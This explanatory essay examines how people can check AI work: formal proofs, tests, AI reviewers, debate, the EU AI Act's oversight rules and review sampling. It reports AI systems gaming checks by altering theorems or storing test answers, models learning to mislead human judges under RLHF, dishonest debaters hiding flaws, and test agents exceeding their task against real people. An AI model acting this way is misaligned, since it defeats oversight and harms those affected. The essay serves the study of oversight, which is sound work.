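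Other tools guard against cheating. One listed on Lean Reservoir has a person write the intended theorem in a separate file, then checks that the AI's proof is of exactly that theorem and uses only permitted axioms. Without such a check, an AI system could change the theorem slightly, or add it as an axiom and then prove it in one line.

For a careful user, misreading the theorem is now probably a bigger risk than a fault in Lean. But most of the analysis the clinic manager needs to check can't be stated as a theorem. Lean could confirm that the savings follow from the rent and staffing assumptions, but not that the nurses will agree to move.

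### What passing a test establishes

Most software comes with tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, so passing shows only that the program got that case right. If the shop tests its checkout with items at $10 and $20, the tests pass because rounding to whole dollars doesn't change the discounted prices of $9 and $18. The error appears only with a price like $12.50.

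Nobody can test every input. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

A proof can cover every input at once. In his talk *Lean* (2026), de Moura describes how an AI system translated zlib, a library for compressing files, into Lean. The new version passed its tests, and the AI system then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. But the theorem doesn't cover everything a user wants, because a program that left every file at its full size could also satisfy it. It is easier to check whether files get smaller by compressing a few than by writing a proof.

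Tests are much weaker when the same model writes both the code and the tests. Suppose a shop asks for 10% off "when customers spend $50", meaning $50 or more, but the model interprets this as more than $50. A customer who buys four items at $12.50 should pay $45, but the code charges $50. The model's test also uses $50 as the correct charge, so it passes.

Such tests still catch code that crashes or doesn't match the model's interpretation of the task. They can't catch an error in that interpretation, because the code and the tests are both based on it. The owner could write down a few expected results before seeing the code, including one for a basket of exactly $50, which takes a few minutes and no programming. When an AI system translates an existing program, the old version can supply the expected results.

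Rewarding a model for passing tests can also lead to reward hacking, such as storing the expected answers. Keeping some tests hidden from the model makes this harder.

Developers see faults that get past automatic checks. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered the question, 27% said they came across subtly incorrect code at least half the time. Forty percent thought this had become more common since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 26% thought it had become less common.

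Interviewees said that such code may pass its tests or fix the immediate problem but cause harm elsewhere. In one case, an AI system's fix solved the intended problem but introduced a fault in how nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the fix.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, but it may also miss them or report problems that don't exist. Companies already use such reviewers widely, including the company that ordered its engineers to double their output.

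Among the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 82% had used AI for review themselves. Of those asked, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse, while 68% thought it had made reviewing faster and 11% thought it had made it slower. But 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 35% said the comments were inaccurate that often.

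Developers who used AI review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with too much to review turn to AI, which is more plausible than AI review causing the backlog. AI may well save time on each review, but not enough to offset the growing number of reviews. It also creates some new checking, since 89% of those who had seen AI comments checked whether the comments were valid or relevant.

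These are opinions, and developers can misjudge how much AI helps them. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) instead compared what happened to AI agents' pull requests in public projects when only AI agents had reviewed them and when only people had.

| Reviewed by | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
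| Only AI agents | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI agents should not replace human reviewers, but merge rates are poor evidence for this. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has done the job well but lowers the merge rate. People may also choose to review the changes they expect to merge, while changes that nobody wants get only an automatic review.

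The researchers also examined the 98 changes that only AI agents had reviewed and that were closed without merging. In 60.2% of them, at most 30% of the comments raised a serious or important problem, as identified mainly by keywords. This suggests that many comments were noise. But the researchers didn't do the same count for merged changes, so they couldn't tell whether noisy comments made people abandon the work.

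### When the author and the reviewer share errors

To know how much protection a second checker adds, it isn't enough to know its catch rate. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 30% of what the first missed, and together they miss

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

Two checkers that each miss 30% of errors still miss 30% together if they miss exactly the same ones. If the second misses two thirds of the errors the first missed, they miss 20% together.

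The same reasoning applies when AI both writes and reviews the code. If a model misunderstood the discount when it wrote the code, another copy may read the request the same way and approve the result. Chowdhury and colleagues note that AI agents often review code from the same provider.

A checking model from a different provider may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Code review is quite unlike answering multiple-choice questions, so the 60% figure can't be applied to it, but the result makes it a poor default to assume that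 two models' errors are independent.

Newman and colleagues found that 55% of the developers they asked had used several AI agents or repeated passes on one pull request, or had seen others do so. This ranked among the most helpful ways to improve AI review. Some interviewees found that the agents reported the same issues. Extra reviewers also add false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of sound changes, independently of each other, together they flag 19%.

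Checks that work in different ways are more likely to miss different errors. Running the program on an example from the shop's owner can expose a misreading that three AI reviewers share. A company could measure the overlap by recording the errors it discovers later and which of its checks missed each one.

### From a whole answer to one disputed point

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. In one method, an AI system writes a critique and a person decides whether the criticism is right. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge chooses between them. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method.

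In the clinic analysis, one system might defend the closure by claiming it would save £200,000 a year. The other replies that this figure counts the rent as saved from the first day, although the lease has three years left. The first can then concede the point or claim that the lease has a break clause. If it claims one, the other requests the clause's location, and the manager only has to check the lease for it instead of judging the whole forty-page analysis.

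This depends on the opponent finding the flaw. If both systems make the same wrong assumption about the lease, they won't disagree about it and the manager will never check it. The disputed point also has to be one that could change the conclusion, and the manager has to be able to settle it.

A dishonest debater can also build an argument from so many plausible steps that the opposing AI can't find the faulty one, even though it recognizes that the conclusion is wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Human checkers have the same difficulty with long documents.

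Early experiments with human judges were encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered difficult questions about a story they could not read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read it, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

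The judges in both experiments could have understood the text but had no access to it. Debaters could show them genuine quotations, which settled many disputes. But someone who lacks expertise may read the decisive passage and still not understand it.

Critiques had more mixed results. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, much as Leike had suggested. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they helped mostly by removing false alarms.

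### Training on human approval

Developers often train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the training rewards answers that seem right. Wen and colleagues tested for this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions about long texts and programming problems and giving people only a few minutes to judge each answer.

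After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the models were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the judges thought of, and the code had become harder to read.

Those models are old, but the incentive remains wherever people reward work they can't check properly. It applies to AI critics and debaters too, since a critic that people reward for convincing them could learn to make weak objections sound serious. Rewarding a model for producing formal proofs or passing hidden tests avoids this problem, but only for work that has a precise specification.

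### Newer results with human judges

More recent experiments have used questions on which judges start with strong opinions or need outside evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. People with mainstream beliefs gained the most, about 15 points, but even sceptics, who started out with mistaken views, gained about 5.

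Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Assigning each case to the AI or a person based on the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. Giving people an AI assistant improved their accuracy further, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only the evidence it had found worked better, which fits the earlier result that source links helped people more than explanations did.

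In Palod's 2026 experiment, judges saw arguments for and against each answer, a simple form of debate without replies. The experiment came closest to testing judges who lack the necessary expertise, and it found the smallest benefit. With replies, one side could have challenged a specific line of a calculation, which might have given the judges something to check.

All these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judges. The manager's hardest question is whether the nurses will move to another site if the clinic closes. A debate could alert the manager to that assumption, but the manager would learn more by asking the nurses.

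## What can human oversight still guarantee?

Laws and employers usually hold a person responsible for the result, even where machines do most of the checking. Under this arrangement, usually called human oversight, someone has the job of noticing an AI system's faults and can correct or stop it. Reviewers in several of the experiments described so far noticed only about half of the faults, so human oversight may guarantee much less than the name suggests.

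### What EU law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in certain products already subject to the EU safety rules listed in Annex I, and AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring and asylum decisions. AI used to analyse whether to close a clinic would probably not count as high-risk, since it does not assess individual people.

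The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to override the system and stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

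When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires any organisation that uses a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and suspend the system if the organisation has reason to think it poses certain risks.

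None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. There is therefore no enforcement record to show whether the rules make overseers better at catching errors.

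Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act only requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, not to reduce the bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will only add a notice to the instructions. Training about automation bias helped only partly in Skitka's flight simulations, and such a notice will probably help less.

The provider also doesn't control how many cases an overseer has to review in a day or how tired they are. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the organisation using the system should share the duty, because it decides the workload. They also warn that a provider could comply by making its system express more doubt, which might lead people to reject good output.

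Enforcement will be difficult because one bad decision isn't enough to prove that an overseer was biased. Experts could look for signs such as overly quick approvals, but they may not know what the right decision was. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a hiring system selects three out of ten women and four out of ten men for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's fairness standard of 80%. An overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law may lead to yet another answer.

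*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise finds it hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. A regulator can confirm that an overseer attended a course much more easily than that the overseer would notice a mistake.

### Responsible for a decision the machine has made

The right to override a machine may mean little in practice. *Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) considers a computer consultant that asks for data, offers a solution and leaves the user to accept or reject it. The user remains responsible for the outcome, and Woods called the danger a "responsibility/authority double-bind". If wrongly overriding the machine could have serious consequences, the user may never override it, and is then responsible for decisions the machine effectively makes. Or the user may reject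 everything, perhaps by looking for reasons to call the machine unreliable.

The clinic manager could easily end up in this position. If the manager rejects the recommendation and the deficit grows, the board will ask why they ignored a forty-page analysis. If they accept it and patients lose access to care, they are still responsible because they signed it. Woods contrasts this with referring a problem to a human specialist, who generally takes on both the authority and the responsibility.

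Woods also quotes a description of engineers using a program to lay out circuits. The program connects all but five wires, but to fix those the engineer has to rethink the whole problem, because he doesn't know why the program put everything else where it did. Woods therefore wanted machines to give people information that helps them reach a decision, rather than finished solutions to accept or reject. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment supports this, since people did better when the assistant showed its evidence without a verdict.

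Current AI systems give users more choice than Woods's consultant did. The manager can ask for other options, question an assumption or request a version that keeps all four sites open. This loosens the double bind if the manager has time to do it, but on the evening before the board meeting the practical choice may still be whether to sign.

### What a reviewer with a 44% catch rate can deliver

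Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 2% of them, or 20, have a serious flaw. A reviewer catches 44% of the flaws in the outputs they see, the same rate at which the experienced teachers caught EduPanel's planted errors. If the reviewer reads everything, the share of outputs with a flaw that nobody has caught is

0.02 × (1 − 0.44) = 1.12%,

or about 11 in 1,000. An organisation could truthfully say that a person had checked every output, and more than half of the flaws would still get through. If the reviewer also flagged 10% of the sound outputs, as the teachers did, they would raise 98 false alarms while finding about nine flaws.

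Adding a second reviewer who also misses 56% of flaws would still leave 31% uncaught (0.56²), even if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. It would take six such reviewers to miss fewer than 5%. The same reasoning applies to the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, although reviewers may be much better at comparing faces than the teachers were at judging EduPanel's scores.

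If nobody has time to read everything, the reviewer can check a random sample. Each output in the sample has a 0.02 × 0.44 = 0.88% chance of containing a flaw that the reviewer catches. If the system produces many more outputs than the reviewer samples, the chance of finding at least one flaw in 100 outputs is

1 − (1 − 0.0088)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 59%.

Someone who caught every flaw would have an 87% chance. The result depends heavily on how common the flaw is.

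| Share of outputs with the flaw | Chance of finding one in 100 random reviews | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 67 |
| 2% | 59% | 339 |
| 0.1% | 4% | about 6,800 |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | about 68,000 |

Sampling works well for common faults because finding one example is often enough. If the reviewer finds that a travel-time analysis leaves out patients who don't drive, the organisation can correct the instructions and rerun every analysis that used them, even if the reviewer missed most of the affected documents.

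Random sampling is unlikely to catch a rare fault, even one that could kill someone. If one of 10,000 treatment plans contains a fatal dose, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of leaving that plan out, and a review could protect the patient only if it included their plan. Finding nothing wrong in the sample is also almost no evidence that the other plans are safe, because the sample would nearly always look fine either way.

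### Choosing what to check in full

Whether a particular output deserves a full check depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. With the same 2% flaw rate and 44% catch rate, a review saves an average of 0.0088*L*, where *L* is the time lost to one missed flaw. The review is worth doing only if *L* is at least 114 times as long as the review itself. For a thirty-minute review, that is about 57 hours. False alarms and repair time raise that figure.

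This favours fully checking outputs that could cause serious or irreversible harm, and sampling the rest. But a full check by someone who misses 56% of flaws doesn't make a dangerous output safe. Those outputs also need a more expert reviewer, a check that works differently, or some limit on the damage if the check fails.

Directing reviewers to the riskiest outputs can help a great deal. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 outputs contain half of the 20 flaws, and the organisation can tell which 100 they are. Reviewing them would catch 4.4 flaws on average, compared with 0.88 for 100 chosen at random. But an organisation that reviewed only the outputs it considered risky would never find out if it was wrong about the others, so it should also review a small random sample of those.

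### Testing whether people understand what they approve

A higher catch rate would improve all of these figures, and making sure people understand the work they approve may be one way to raise it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing this understanding at the leading AI companies. They cite Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's own reports that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. A fault in these companies' AI research can end up in a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect, and repairing it may mean retraining the model.

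Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and study it before telling the people responsible. They would then call those people at short notice to a meeting similar to a thesis defence, lasting perhaps ninety minutes. Participants could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Each important aspect would need an adequate answer from at least one of them. They would need to understand the design, the code's behaviour and their process thoroughly, and be reasonably familiar with the results. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general often can't.

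If the team failed the audit, it would have to pause work on that contribution and halt any release, internal or external, of systems that depend on it until it showed it had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. To encourage honesty, a failed audit would not count against anyone's performance review.

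Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example of a team whose program runs many training experiments and automatically passes on the best-scoring model. When an experiment stops early, the program gives it the median score of the completed experiments, so a failed experiment could win. The team lead, however, says that the program ignores experiments that stop early. The team explains the overall design well but fails an audit, even though people had reviewed every pull request and all the tests had passed.

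In the other example, an engineer leaves out a strange test result and can't justify doing so. The team passes with recommendations, because the engineer understands what was done and the audit doesn't grade the quality of the research. A pass would therefore show that people understood their work, not that the work was correct.

The same sampling formula gives the number of audits needed. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. Even if they recognised it only half the time, 17 audits would still have a 90% chance of finding a failure when a quarter of contributions would fail.

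Nobody has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22, which would take about three months, 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, either staff understood their work or the audits were too weak, and the result could not show which. It would help distinguish the two if the pilot included, without the auditors' knowledge, some people who had studied a contribution for only a day.

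They also expect audits to make people study their work more carefully, and cite the flight experiment by Mosier and colleagues. In that experiment, however, making pilots accountable had no significant effect. The threat of a paused release might motivate a team more than the instructions motivated those pilots, and a small preliminary study could test this.

### Are people reviewing less?

Bodkin and colleagues studied whether human attention is declining by examining 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end of the later period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace.

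The table leaves out accounts that submit very large numbers of pull requests. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a human review | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Same, weighted by contributors | 70–74% | 78% | 78% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
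| Average lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |

In a typical month, the share of changes that people reviewed was 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use than for other changes. But the gap disappears when each repository is weighted by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. A few busy repositories with many AI changes and little review seem to explain most of the gap. In a typical contributor's project, people were about as likely to review AI changes as any others.

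Comments per 1,000 lines fell by more than half, which Bodkin and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. Part of the decline comes from larger pull requests, since comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which reviewers may sensibly ignore. Still, people now write fewer comments on changes that are much longer and therefore harder to review.

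Human review fell most for the 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% in June 2026, so much of the decline comes from other repositories. The 42 accounts use automation to submit changes, but the researchers did not determine how much of their work came from AI. Overall, human review became less common but did not disappear, and the data don't measure how well reviewers understood what they read.

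### How much understanding does an overseer need?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the least understanding of a task that a person needs to oversee AI meaningfully. They argue that oversight below this threshold is empty, because the person can still approve or reject the output but can't work out what has gone wrong or what to do about it.

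A person can meet the threshold without being able to do the work alone. A doctor could rely on AI for diagnoses but would need to be able to think of alternative explanations, notice contradictions and recognise when a case needs a specialist. The clinic manager wouldn't have to build a cost model, but would need to understand that the savings depend on the lease and the nurses, and know when to call an accountant.

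Someone who checks carefully today may gradually lose the skill to do so, as Bainbridge warned. This loss is different from automation bias, which concerns how people behave when they make a decision. Lin and colleagues expect the loss to stay hidden while the AI system works well, then become obvious when something unusual happens.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment on learning with AI supports part of this argument, but it did not test whether oversight collapses suddenly at some point. Lin and colleagues propose such a threshold as a position to guide design, not as an experimental result. Understanding could also decline gradually, with people catching slightly fewer errors over time. An organisation would then have to choose an acceptable level, because there would be no threshold to find.

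An organisation can keep track of what nobody has checked, instead of setting a minimum for the person. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) applies this idea to scientific research. Verification debt is the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a claim. An unchecked idea is harmless while everyone treats it as a guess, but it becomes debt when someone uses it to support another claim or a decision.

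To manage the debt, Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a map that links each question to its claims, assumptions, sources, tests and outcomes. The map records whether a person or an AI system contributed each item, and whether anyone has checked it. At points they call decision gates, someone accountable must either make sure people have checked the items the next step depends on or explicitly accept the remaining debt. They don't want researchers to check everything, because that would halt research.

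In the clinic analysis, the map would link the claim that closing the smallest site saves £200,000 a year to the assumption that the rent stops immediately, and link that assumption to the lease. The board's vote would be the decision gate. If the manager found that the lease had three years left, the map would show which other claims to revise. If there was no time to read the lease, the board would at least know that nobody had read it.

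The framework comes from a commentary, and the commentary's evidence for the problem doesn't test whether the map solves it. For example, it cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. AI could draw much of the map, but Celik and Al-Hashimi say experts must check it, which adds to the experts' work. An error in the map could also be hard to notice. If the map failed to link the savings to the lease, the manager might trust the savings more than before.

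### Can people oversee work they don't understand?

The argument for requiring reviewers to understand the work is that their approval is otherwise uninformative. A reviewer who can't tell good work from bad might approve 90% of outputs regardless of quality. If 20 of 1,000 outputs were flawed, this reviewer would approve, on average, 882 sound ones and 18 flawed ones. The flawed share of approved outputs would be 2%, the same as before the review. Lin and colleagues add that such a reviewer mainly protects the institution by giving it someone to blame.

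AI systems' behavior may also become harder to follow. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Longer explanations won't necessarily help. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that when explanations exceed what people can process, people can end up relying on intuition or following the AI system blindly.

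People safely use many things they don't understand. Doctors could see what aspirin did, so they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. Similarly, an organisation could oversee AI by judging its results, limiting the damage it can do and keeping the power to stop it. Parts of Article 14 of the EU AI Act fit this approach, such as the provision for a stop button, which someone can press without understanding the system's reasoning.

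Some AI developers are already moving in this direction. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, expects people to set goals for hundreds or thousands of AI agents and step in only when something looks wrong, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Cherny wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was one step short of this. Bodkin and colleagues consider this way of working dangerous because nothing in the process confirms that anyone understands the work. They also quote an Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and they have no idea what they have been doing.

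Checking results without understanding the work can be enough if faults become visible before they do serious harm. Suppose a hospital group wants to use AI-written scheduling software for 10,000 patients, and a hidden fault would make 5% of them miss their appointments. If the group tries the software on 100 patients first, the chance that the fault makes at least one of them miss an appointment is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. About five patients would be affected instead of 500. Staff would not need to read the code to catch the fault, but they would have to notice that the software caused the missed appointments.

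The same trial would be nearly useless for detecting a fault that affects one patient in 10,000, or one whose effects take years to appear. If an AI system wrongly tells patients that they don't need a cancer test, a month of normal results proves little. Someone has to understand the advice well enough to judge it in advance, or compare it with cases whose outcomes doctors already know.

The power to stop also depends on someone noticing in time. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. These measures limit what agents can do even if nobody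 knows why the agents acted that way, but the institute introduced them only after the agents had acted.

The manager could likewise ask the board to shorten the smallest clinic's opening hours for three months before giving up the lease. This would show whether its patients travel to the other sites, and the board could restore the hours if they don't. But that would not bring back any nurses who had heard the clinic might close and taken other jobs.
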